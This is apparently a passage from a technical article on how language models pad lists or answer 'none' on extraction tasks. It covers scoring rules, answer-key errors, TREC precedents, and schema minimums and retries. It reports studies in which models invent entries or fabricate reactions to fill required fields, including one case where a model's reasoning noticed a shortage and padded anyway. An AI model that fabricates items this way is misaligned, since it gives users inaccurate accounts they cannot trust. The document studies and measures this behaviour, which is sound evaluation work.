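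This evidence is limited to two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Newer evidence from lists is also mixed. In an exploratory test by Barali and Paudel, letting models think before answering increased padding in two out of three. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that reasoning helped on a simpler task, in which models had to pick out the words in a 15-word list that met a spelling rule. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98. Because the effect seems to depend on the task, a builder should test a model in every reasoning setting that users will have.

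Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would score 100%. They also measured what share of abstentions were appropriate, but gave this less attention because the models rarely abstained when they shouldn't.

That is no longer true of all models. For their ArcticAbstain benchmark, described in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers and made two versions of each. One version offered the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times.

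| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
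| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

When the answer was present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing the answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. After correction for testing eight models at once, the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable.

Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions with no right option and Terra on 1.5%, but most of that difference was already there when the right option was available. Those two figures alone would therefore exaggerate how much better Astra is at noticing that the answer is missing. The first column of figures measures a habit of abstaining, and the last measures how much the model responds to the missing answer. The same distinction matters for an assistant trained to say "none", because training could easily change how often it says "none" without improving how it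 responds to the text.

A small change could also be partly due to gaps in the models' scientific knowledge, since a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing. But these gaps can't explain everything. Based on the published scores, Terra seems to have picked the right answer about 52% of the time when it was available. Some of those picks were presumably lucky guesses, but Terra still chose a wrong option 98.5% of the time when the right answer was removed. Astra answered only 37% of the questions when the right option was present and got roughly nine in ten of those right, yet it still chose a wrong option on 26% of the questions when the right one was removed.

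The figures may not apply directly to lists. Multiple-choice questions push a model to choose something, and the researchers used only one prompt. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some options marked wrong may be right. A mailbox test doesn't require subject knowledge, so a small change in the model's answers between twins would be stronger evidence that it was not responding to the text.

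### Counting blind

The last step is to have people count the items without seeing the answer key, each other's work or any model's list. A person who sees a key that lists one request is likely to check that request and stop looking. Each person should write down the items as well as the total, because two people can both count one request but have different sentences in mind.

People often disagree about the right answer. When three people rated whether films matched QUEST queries, all three agreed on only 61.4% of the film-query pairs. In one example from *TyDi QA-WANA*, two annotators marked the same answer and a third found none. Barali and Paudel each did blind counts for 40 documents, and their counts matched their answer key on 35 and 38 of them.

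Test builders can drop items that annotators disagree on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes a test that began with 2,858 supposedly unanswerable questions and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. This makes the answer key more reliable but the test easier, since the discarded cases are often ones that models will also get wrong. It seems better to keep those cases and report results on them separately.

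### How a faulty key turns true items into padding

Suppose an email contains two requests but the answer key lists only one. An assistant that finds both gets a precision of 1/2 and appears to over-count, while one that returns only the listed request gets full marks. The error is worse when the key wrongly lists no requests, because every item in the correct reply is then scored as padding and an empty reply gets full marks.

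Even a low rate of labeling errors can distort the scores. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions, 7% had an answer. At that rate, about two of the 30 "empty" emails in the mailbox would contain a request, and a perfect assistant would score 28 out of 30 on that cell, two points below an assistant that always answered "none".

Answer keys for list benchmarks are often incomplete. One of the creators of QAMPARI (Amouyal and colleagues) spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 questions looking for answers missing from the key. He or she found some for 70% of the questions, with an average of about three extra answers per question. Adding these raised precision but did not change the ranking of the models tested. Malaviya and colleagues examined entries that their best system had listed but that were not in the key, and judged 28.8% of them to be right. Nearly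 all of these were missing from the Wikipedia categories used to build the key.

Such errors in the answer key may lower the scores of better models more. Zhang points out that a strong system loses points for correct answers to questions a weak system would get wrong anyway. Progress in reducing padding could then appear to stall because of errors in the key. Keys can also list too many items. Zhang corrected one that counted 17 entries in a table of 15 because some cells ran over two lines. A complete list would have seemed to be missing two items.

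*Judging Is Not Enumerating* gives reasons for caution about using language models to write answer keys, even though they are cheap. It tested Qwen2.5 models on the 15-word lists because a program could supply the exact answers. When asked to list the qualifying words, the smallest model had an F1 of 0.26 and the largest 0.48. When asked about one word at a time, the same models scored 0.60 and 0.77. In a separate collection of 43,227 test items in actual use, omissions in model-written keys outnumbered wrong inclusions by about ten to one, though that count relied on another model's judgement.

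Models can also list too many items. In one of the word-list experiments, three setups of a 7-billion-parameter model listed between 5.5 and 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 qualified. They still missed some of the right words, so an answer key of about the right length may include wrong items and omit right ones.

Asking a second model to review the answer key helps mainly with finding wrong entries. The researchers planted errors in keys for a synonym task and asked Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to correct them. The models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. GPT-5.1 seemed to do much better on the word lists, restoring 64% of missing entries. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that were already complete, so its suggestions were weak evidence that anything was missing.

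If a precise rule defines the set, it is better to have a model write the rule as a short program, which then produces the answer key. Qwen2.5 models did this almost perfectly for the word lists, with an F1 of at least 0.98. No such program exists for requests in emails, so there it is better to have a model judge each sentence of an email separately and a person check the results.

The empty cell should also get a deliberate search for missing items. Several different models can each list anything that might be a request, and a person then judges every entry that is not in the key. Search researchers call this *pooling*, and Malaviya and colleagues suggest it as a way to fill the gaps in QUEST. Judging a named candidate is much easier than noticing that an item is missing. The pool should not come only from the model under test, since the key would then gain the missing items that this model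 found but still lack those that only other models would have found.

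## Scoring a list when the right answer is nothing

When an email contains no requests and an assistant correctly answers "none", precision, recall and F1 are all 0/0. The scoring program has to replace that with a number, which determines whether an assistant earns more points by answering "none" when that is correct or by always listing something.

Suppose only one sentence in an email could be a request, and the probability that it is one is 0.3. Listing the sentence scores 0.3 on average. Answering "none" scores 0.7 on average if a correct "none" earns 1 point, but always scores 0 if a correct "none" earns 0 points.

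Some test builders avoid the problem by dropping every case with an empty key, but then the test never penalizes an assistant for adding items when the right answer is nothing. Others skip only the cases where the score is undefined. A padded list then scores 0, while a correct "none" is left out of the average, which has roughly the same effect as giving it the assistant's average score on the other emails. For the doubtful sentence, "none" is then the better reply only if that average is above 3/7, or about 0.43, so an assistant with a lower average would gain by guessing.

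A builder can also pool the entries from all the emails and calculate a single F1 score. The table shows the result of each method on the example mailbox, which has 110 requests in 70 emails and none in the other 30. The padding assistant lists every request correctly but adds one false entry for each of the 30 emails without requests.

| Treatment of empty sets | Perfect assistant | Padding assistant | Always "none" |
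|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "none" scores 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Correct "none" scores 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Emails with an empty key dropped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All entries pooled | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Scoring a correct "none" as 0 or dropping the empty emails gives the padding assistant the same mark as the perfect one. With pooling, padding lowers the score by only 0.12, and would lower it less if the other emails had longer lists. Anyone who reports an average F1 should therefore score a correct "none" as 1 and say so. Even then, a padded list for an empty email scores 0 whether it has one false entry or ten.

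### How F1 can pay for padding

F1 can also reward padding when the set is not empty. Suppose exactly one of three sentences in an email is a request, and the assistant has no idea which.

| Sentences listed | Chance that the request is among them | F1 if it is | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Two | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| Three | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The best strategy is to list all three, although two are certain to be wrong. Listing *m* of *N* such candidates gives an expected F1 of 2*m*/(*N*(*m* + 1)), which rises with every entry added. With ten candidates, listing one scores 0.10 on average and listing all ten scores 0.18.

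Requiring an exact match removes this incentive. One guess has a 1/3 chance of being exactly right, and a list of two or three has no chance. But exact matching gives no credit for a list that includes nine of ten requests, so it works better as a second score than alone.

### A penalty for each false entry

Another option is to give 1 point for each true entry, subtract λ points for each false one, and give 0 for anything left out. An entry that is true with probability *p* then changes the expected score by

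p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Adding it pays when this is above zero, which means when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by Chow. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 3 and 90% when λ is 9. To get a threshold of *t*, a builder sets λ to *t*/(1 − *t*).

λ is the number of true items that one false entry cancels out. Someone willing to delete three wrong entries to gain one more request has a λ of 1/3 and should want to see anything with more than a 25% chance of being a request. The forced minimum that Barali and Paudel tried, with about nine more requests found for about 80 more entries to delete, is worthwhile only if λ is below 9/80, or about 0.11.

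This rule never produces 0/0. For the sentence with a 0.3 chance of being a request, "none" scores 0 and listing it scores 0.3 − 0.7λ on average, so "none" is better when λ is above about 0.43. Unlike with F1, whether an entry is worth adding doesn't depend on how good the rest of the list is.

One limitation of the rule is that it scores individual entries, while "none" is a claim about the whole set. In the example with three sentences, each has a 1/3 chance of being the request. Listing all three gives the best expected score if λ is below 0.5, but listing nothing does if λ is above 0.5, even though the assistant knows that the email contains a request. The most useful reply would quote the three sentences and explain that one of them is a request, but neither F1 nor the penalty rule can give credit for that explanation.

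The rule also gives 0 to both a correct "none" and a false empty. A builder who wants to reward a correct "none" can add a bonus of *b* points for it. If an email has one doubtful sentence and nothing else, listing the sentence then pays when

p > (λ + b)/(1 + λ + b).

With λ and *b* both at 1, the threshold for adding a first entry rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After that the bonus is already lost, so the threshold for further entries is 1/2.

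The prompt should state the penalty, because an assistant can't choose the right threshold without knowing it. A perfectly rational assistant would use that threshold, but Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on this scoring rule can push a model towards refusing everything.

### NIL answers in question answering

Search researchers dealt with empty answers long before chatbots, mostly at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. In TREC's question answering track, programs looked for answers in a collection of documents. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 2001 track, that year's questions were the first not guaranteed to have an answer in the collection, and a program could return "NIL" to indicate that there was none. NIST's *Main Task* page for 2001 lists 49 questions for which "NIL" was correct,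 and its *2003 QA Main Task* page lists 30.

By 2004 the track had separate scores for these answers. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, reports that "NIL" was correct for 22 of the 230 short factual questions and earned the same credit as any other correct answer. Voorhees also gives each program's *NIL precision*, the share of its "NIL" answers that were correct, and its *NIL recall*, the share of those 22 questions that it answered with "NIL". The last column below is calculated from those two figures.

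| Team | Accuracy, all 230 questions | NIL precision | NIL recall | Correct "NIL" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corp. | 77.0% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 12 of 14 |
| University of Wales, Bangor | 64.3% | 24.7% | 86.4% | 19 of 77 |
| National University of Singapore | 62.6% | 33.3% | 27.3% | 6 of 18 |
| IBM Research | 31.3% | undefined | 0% | none given |

The Bangor and Singapore programs differed by less than two points in accuracy, but Bangor's wrongly answered "NIL" to 58 questions, 28% of those that had an answer, and Singapore's to only 12. Bangor's program also correctly answered "NIL" to more unanswerable questions than the other three, so on NIL recall alone it would have looked like the best at recognising missing answers. A program that always answered "NIL" would have had perfect NIL recall but an accuracy of 9.6%.

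The same evaluation had list questions, which Voorhees scored by F1. When an assessor decided that one of the 56 questions had no correct answers, the organisers dropped it. The other 55 had between two and 41 answers each, so this part of the evaluation could not measure whether systems added items to a list that should have been empty.

### Silent days on Twitter

The problem came up again at TREC in 2015, when programs in the Microblog track had to monitor a live sample of Twitter and send users tweets on topics they cared about. The task continued in 2016 in the Real-Time Summarization track. A program could send up to ten tweets per topic per day, but on some days nothing relevant appeared. The organisers called these *silent days*.

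The main score for 2016 was *expected gain*, a form of precision. A highly relevant tweet earned 1, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one 0. The day's score was the total divided by the number of tweets sent. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track*, by Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, describes two ways to score silent days, when there were no relevant tweets to send. Under *EG-1*, a program scored 1 on a silent day if it sent nothing and 0 if it sent anything. Under *EG-0*, every program scored 0 on a silent day, so sending tweets that day did not lower its score.

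A program that never sent a tweet would have scored 0.2339 on EG-1, higher than 25 of the 41 submitted entries did. The best entry scored 0.2698. *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports similar results for 2015. On that year's main score, which also penalised delay, sending nothing would have scored 0.2471, and most systems did worse.

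The gap between an entry's EG-1 and EG-0 scores is the credit it received for sending nothing. The entry with the highest EG-1 score in 2016 scored only 0.0483 on EG-0, so over four fifths of its EG-1 score came from this credit. Assessors judged 56 topics over ten days, or 560 topic-days. Doing nothing scored 0.2339, which means that 131 of these topic-days were silent. The EG-1 winner earned credit for silence on about 124 topic-days, while the entry with the highest EG-0 score earned it on about 18. That entry sent 2,236 tweets, five times as many as the EG-1 winner, and came 36th on EG-1.

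Tan and colleagues compared the two treatments of silent days on the 2015 entries and found no discernible relationship between the scores. They thought both treatments could be justified. Rewarding silence makes sense because users who follow many topics don't want a stream of useless notifications. But users can't tell whether a silent program was right, because they don't know what it might have missed, so it is unclear why they would give it credit. This objection is weaker for an email, which the user can open and read, but it applies to a web search.

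Tan and colleagues also noted that rewarding silence makes a program hard to tune, because a single tweet on a silent day takes its score for that day from 1 to 0. The organisers responded in 2017 with *EG-p*, which subtracts 0.1 for each tweet sent on a silent day. In a five-period example from *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS* (Hubert, Moreno and colleagues, 2017), a program that sends one unwanted tweet in each of two silent periods scores 0.33 under EG-1 and 0.69 under EG-p.

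The softer penalty makes guessing attractive again. Suppose a program has found one tweet that is highly relevant with probability 0.3, and nothing else worth sending that day. Under EG-1, the expected score is 0.7 for sending nothing and 0.3 for sending the tweet. Under EG-p, sending nothing still scores 0.7, but sending the tweet scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. Sending it gives the higher expected score whenever its chance of being relevant is above 1/11, or about 9%, which is Chow's threshold for a λ of 0.1. The penalty is this small only because the organisers divided it by the daily limit of ten tweets, which Hubert and colleagues call arbitrary. A builder who wants a penalty that grows with the length of a padded list should choose its size directly.

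Lin and colleagues also reported a score called *gain minus pain*, a slightly different form of the penalty rule above. They used three settings, equivalent to a λ of about 2, 1 and 0.5. All 41 entries scored below zero on all three, so an entry that sent nothing would have ranked first each time. The entry that came closest to zero sent only nine tweets.

Users may still have been better off with these programs. The negative scores came from NIST's assessors, who judged the tweets after the event. During the test, students also received tweets on their phones for topics they had chosen. They called the tweet both relevant and new in 57% of their 338 judgements of tweets from the EG-1 winner. At that rate, a program gets a positive score when λ is 1. The two groups judged different samples of tweets, but the contrast suggests that the answer key can matter as much as the penalty.

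The official scoring tool also had a loophole. It assigned each tweet to the day it was published, not the day the program sent it. Hubert and colleagues point out that a program could therefore send an old tweet on a silent day and still get full marks for sending nothing. A test of list requests has a similar loophole if the scoring program checks only the list, because an assistant could return an empty list and put the padding in the sentence below it.

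If silence earns credit, a program that crashed would score the same as one that correctly found nothing to send. Requiring an explicit answer, like "NIL" in the question answering track, avoids this. In a mailbox test, a blank reply or an error message should not count as a correct "none".

### What to report separately

A single score can't show what an assistant is doing wrong. The table compares three invented assistants on the mailbox, each of which gets 85 emails exactly right.

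- Assistant A adds one false entry to 15 of the emails that contain no requests.
- Assistant B answers "none" for 15 of the emails that contain one request.
- Assistant C lists one wrong sentence in place of the request in 15 of those emails.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, with a correct "none" scoring 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact matches | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
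| Over-counts on empty sets | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| False empties | 0 of 70 | 15 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Missed items | 0 of 110 | 15 of 110 | 15 of 110 |
| Lists of the right length | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

All three have the same average F1 and the same number of exact matches, but A needs training to stop adding entries, B needs training to search more thoroughly, and C has trouble recognising a request. A score that only compared the number of entries with the number of requests would give C full marks.

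A report should therefore give at least these four figures:

- **Over-counts on empty sets:** the share of empty sets for which the assistant listed anything, along with the average number of entries it listed.
- **False empties:** the share of non-empty sets for which it answered "none".
- **Missed items:** the share of all true items that it left out, including those lost to false empties.
- **Exact matches:** the share of lists with every true item and nothing else, given separately for sets of zero, one, two, and three or more items.

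Giving counts as well as percentages helps, because 10% of 30 empty emails is only three emails. If a developer needs one number for ranking models, the penalty rule with a stated λ is a reasonable choice, as long as the four figures appear beside it. The results should also include a row for an assistant that always answers "none", as the TREC organisers did with their empty entry. Without that row, few readers of the 2016 results would have guessed that a score of 0.23 was no better than returning nothing.

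Scoring categories designed for non-empty answers may need changing. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a test of web research, sorts replies into fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extra answers. When the right answer is an empty set, a reply of "none" meets the definitions of both fully correct and fully incorrect, because it matches the key but has no item in common with it.

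### How often a "none" is wrong

A user who reads "none" wants to know how likely that answer is to be correct. The likelihood depends on how often the right answer is "none" and on the assistant's error rates.

Suppose 5 of every 100 list requests have no correct items. An assistant correctly answers "none" for 90% of these and wrongly answers "none" for 3% of the rest. That gives 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 correct "none" answers and 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 wrong ones, so about 39% of its 7.35 "none" answers are wrong.

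With the same two error rates, the result changes greatly with the share of empty sets.

| Empty sets per 100 requests | Correct "none" answers | False "none" answers | Share of "none" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.97 | 77% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.85 | 39% |
| 25 | 22.5 | 2.25 | 9% |
| 50 | 45 | 1.5 | 3% |

If a test set has equal numbers of emails containing zero, one, two, and three or more requests, the correct list is empty for 25 of every 100 emails, and about one in 11 of the assistant's "none" answers would be wrong. If the correct list is empty for only 5% of users' queries, nearly two in five of the same assistant's "none" answers would be wrong. The equal groups are still useful for measuring the two error rates. But to estimate how far users can trust a "none", the developer has to combine those rates with the share of real queries, measured in a random sample,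 for which the correct list is empty.

Catching more of the empty sets would barely lower the share of "none" answers that are wrong, which would still be 36% if the assistant caught all five. To cut that share to 10% while catching 90% of the empty sets, the assistant would need a false-empty rate of about 0.5%. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 570 non-empty sets and get no false empties.

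The base rate also affects whether more training against padding is worthwhile. Per 100 requests, this assistant pads an average of about 0.5 lists that should be empty and gives almost three false empties. If both errors are equally bad, training that eliminated the remaining padding but raised the false-empty rate from 3% to just over 3.5% would leave users no better off.

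## Stated counts, required fields and retries

The easiest way to reduce padding is to stop requesting items that may not exist. A user may write "find the three mistakes in this paragraph" without having counted them. A developer may require at least one entry in every reply, and a program may reject a correct empty list and make the model try again. Fixing these problems takes minutes and no training, and it shows how much padding is left for training to remove.

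### How a format can require items

Programs that process a model's replies usually need them in a fixed format. The most common is JSON, which writes a list as entries between square brackets, so an empty list is `[]`. Developers describe the format they want in a *JSON Schema*. For the mailbox, it might include this:

```
"requests": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {"type": "string"},
  "minItems": 3
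}
```

`minItems` is the smallest number of entries that the schema accepts. Alan's email contains only one request, so a reply that lists only true items can't satisfy this schema. Without `minItems`, the schema would accept a one-item list for Alan's email and `[]` for a thank-you note.

Schemas can also mark a field as *required*. A required list can still be empty, because `[]` counts as a value. But if a required field is a choice between "positive", "negative" and "mixed", the model has to pick one unless the schema also accepts `null`, which means "no value". In the strict mode that OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes, every field must be required, so developers make a field optional in practice by accepting `null`. The guide warns that a model may hallucinate values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model to return empty values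 in that case.

If a developer only states a minimum list length in the prompt, the model can still write a shorter list. The developer can also enforce the minimum through the decoder, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text. At each step, the decoder then removes every option that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), an allowed option with probability π gets the new probability π/α, where α is the total probability of all the allowed options.

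Suppose a model has listed the one request in Alan's email. It gives a probability of 0.95 to closing the list and 0.05 to adding a comma and another entry. With an enforced minimum of three, the decoder forbids closing the list, so α is 0.05 and the comma's new probability is 0.05/0.05 = 1. The model has to add another entry despite the 0.95 probability it gave to stopping. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from complex documents, similarly notes that a model that only sees the schema can skip difficult fields or return `null`, but enforcement prevents both.

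Depending on the service, a schema constraint may be enforced or only shown to the model. OpenAI's strict mode enforces `minItems`, except for fine-tuned models. Anthropic's API enforces it only for values of 0 and 1, according to the company's *Structured outputs* page. Most of Anthropic's software helpers copy unsupported constraints into the field's description, and some then check the reply against them. If a developer sets a minimum of three, the model would usually see it but could still return fewer items.

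In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, Barali and Paudel found that about 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of strings or objects, but only 24 (0.3%) required two or more. `minItems: 1` is therefore the setting to look for first. A developer may add it to catch replies where the model failed to do the task, but it also rules out a correct empty list.

### What a minimum does to short lists

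To measure the effect, Barali and Paudel used 558 real documents from nine sets, including meeting transcripts, emails, receipts, job advertisements and clinical case reports. Each document held between zero and six true items. They gave each of eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, an instruction such as "List all the requests", a schema and the document. They preregistered the study by publicly filing their main comparisons and methods of analysis before the full run, which kept them from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards.

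The table gives averages for the eight models. The over-count column covers documents with fewer items than the stated number, *k*, which was three or five. The missed-items column uses the same values of *k* but covers every document with at least one item. The last column covers the 105 documents with no items, where *k* was one.

| Condition | Lists that over-counted | True items missed | Empty documents for which the model listed something |
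|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% | 34.9% |
| "Up to *k*" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% | 43.7% |
| "Exactly *k*" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% | 46.5% |
| Maximum shown | 35.7% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Minimum shown | 55.4% | 18.2% | 42.3% |
| Minimum shown, with "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% | 30.0% |

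Giving the models a minimum raised the share of lists that were too long by about 20 percentage points. The increase was largest for Gemma 4 31B. Only 14.4% of its lists were too long without a stated count, the lowest rate of the eight models, but 62.5% were too long with a minimum. A model that does well on plain requests can therefore still pad its lists badly when given a minimum.

The two smallest models gave less clear results. Qwen3.5-0.8B often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, which the scoring program could not read and treated as an empty list. Without that model, the over-count rate rose from 35.0% to 59.8%, so the figures in the table probably understate the effect.

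Several checks suggest that the models were adding false items to reach the minimum when a document held too few true ones. When a document already held at least *k* items, showing the minimum did not lengthen the list. Showing a maximum, which puts the same number in the schema, barely changed the over-count rate. Barali and Paudel also looked at documents where a model had given the right number of entries without seeing a count. Adding a minimum made it pad 35.2% of those lists, while adding a maximum made it pad 5.0%.

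The 90.1% under an enforced minimum mostly follows from the design, since the decoder prevents a shorter list. A model could still avoid padding by writing a placeholder such as "none found" or by repeating an entry, because the researchers counted neither as substantive. This is how 17.6% of the lists for empty documents could meet an enforced minimum of one without padding.

If these averages applied to the mailbox, a model given no count would list something for about 10 of the 30 emails that contain no requests, or about 25 if `minItems: 1` were enforced.

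Putting "up to *k*" in the instruction raised the over-count rate from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though the phrase permits a short list. It also made lists shorter on average, because some very long lists shrank towards *k* while shorter ones grew towards it. A developer who tracked only average length would have missed the extra padding. Even so, "up to *k*" had the best F1 of the eight conditions across all the documents, at 0.60 against 0.53 with no count. It replaced the words "List all", which may account for part of the difference.

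These figures describe open-weight models of moderate size. Six more open-weight models on hosted services also lengthened their lists when given a minimum, but the study did not include closed models such as GPT or Claude. The study also doesn't show how often a minimum exceeds the true count in real use, because the researchers chose documents to fill fixed groups.

### Padding that comes from the document

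One receipt had a single purchase, "ALMOND CHOCO CREAM CHEESE". When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum of three items, it also listed "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL", which were on the receipt but weren't purchases. Ministral 3 14B was shown a minimum of five drugs for a case report that mentioned three. It listed those three and made up two more, "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)" and a sedative, also marked "if applicable".

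When the model was shown a minimum, about 63% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind and about 30% were invented. Most of the rest were pieces of a true item that the model had split in two. A program sorted the entries, and "invented" was its least reliable label. When Barali and Paudel corrected for its errors, the invented share fell to 23%.

Developers sometimes check that each entry occurs in the source document. This check caught nearly all the invented entries, but it accepted 47% of all the extra entries under a shown minimum and 66% under an enforced one. It also rejected about a fifth of the true entries, probably in part because the meeting items were summaries rather than quotations.

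### Repairs when the minimum has to stay

Sometimes a developer can't remove the minimum, for example because another team owns the schema. Barali and Paudel tested two ways to soften it.

One change was to add a line to the prompt: "If the document contains fewer than *k*, list all available ones." This brought the over-count rate slightly below the rate for prompts that stated no count. But the share of missed items rose from 17.0% to 24.3%, which would mean missing about eight more of the mailbox's 110 requests.

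The result also depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31B returned almost exactly to its behaviour without a count. Olmo 3.1 32B over-counted on 18.7% of lists, down from 42.2% with no count, but it missed 34.6% of true items, up from 11.5%. Qwen3.5-27B still over-counted nearly twice as often as with no count. Someone who tested the line on Gemma alone would think it had no drawbacks, so it needs to be tested on the model that will use it.

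The other repair still enforced the minimum but allowed "N/A" as an entry. This cut the over-count rate from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models rarely used the option and still padded over 80% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B overused it, and its share of missed items rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. "N/A" worked better on the empty documents, where the models padded slightly less than with no count.

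Both repairs are second best to deleting the minimum, unless the developer cares mainly about finding every item.

### Retries and extra reasoning

Some software checks each reply against a schema and sends a failing one back to the model with the error. In an example on pyconveyor's *Validation feedback* page, the message sent back includes "List must have at least 1 item" and an instruction to fix the problem. pyconveyor does this by default when the developer supplies a schema, with up to two retries. LiteLLM's *Instructor* page describes the same approach in another library, Instructor.

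Retrying is sensible when the reply is missing a bracket. But when the minimum is three items, a correct list of one request also fails, and the model gets a retry message saying that the list is wrong.

When a reply was shorter than the stated minimum, Barali and Paudel sent it back once, with only the error message. The table covers the replies for documents that actually contained fewer than *k* items.

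| Model | Over-counted before the retry | Over-counted after the retry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

These replies came from cases where the model had returned fewer items than the minimum, so a retry undoes much of what a good model gets right. It would also undo the effect of training if the developer tested the model alone and then deployed it behind a validator. Adding "fewer is fine" to the retry message might help, but Barali and Paudel did not test that. A safer rule is to retry when the JSON is broken and to accept a list whose only problem is that it is too short.

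Extra reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its over-count rate under a shown minimum rose from about 45% to 82%. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less. In almost nine in ten of the padded outputs, the reasoning contained a phrase suggesting that the document held too few items, so the model had apparently detected the shortage and filled the list anyway. This evidence comes from a phrase search, and nobody read the reasoning by hand.

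### Required fields with nothing to put in them

The schemas in *Padding to k* allowed any text in the list. A field with a fixed set of options gives a model less room to say that it has nothing to report. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested thirteen models on inputs that left out the evidence. In one set, 40 social media posts came with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text. The model had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

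- ordinary prose
- JSON in which each field accepted either "insufficient evidence" or `null`
- JSON with no such option, which required a sentiment from a fixed set, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote

The table shows how often the models made up a reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
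| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 made up a reaction once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, and every time when the format had required fields. A developer who tested it in a chat window would have concluded that it was honest about missing evidence, but that conclusion would have been wrong for a product that used required fields.

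The 100% needs careful interpretation because the third format had no valid option for "I don't know" in the sentiment field, so GPT-5.5 could only invent a sentiment or break the format. Haiku broke it in all 40 trials by explaining in prose why it could not fill in the fields, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. These replies are honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat them as errors. GPT-5.5 with the second format was the only combination that avoided both fabrication and broken output in every trial.

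The second format let every model give an honest, valid answer, so its results are stronger evidence of a problem in the models themselves. All nine open-weight models still invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials. Usman then enforced the schemas for five of them. In about 200 trials where these models could answer "insufficient evidence", they never did so for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they did so 12 times for a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. So the models could produce that answer, although the counts don't show why they gave it only there.

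Enforcing an output format can also reduce correct "none" answers in simpler tasks, even when the format allows "none". *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models, in English and Korean, that had to choose one of ten software tools or answer "None" if no tool fitted. Enforcement limited each reply to one line containing a tool name or "None". Compared with free text, it reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not increase them in the other two. It also made the models choose the right tool more often when one existed, so an average over both kinds of task could show an improvement even when correct "None" answers had become less frequent.

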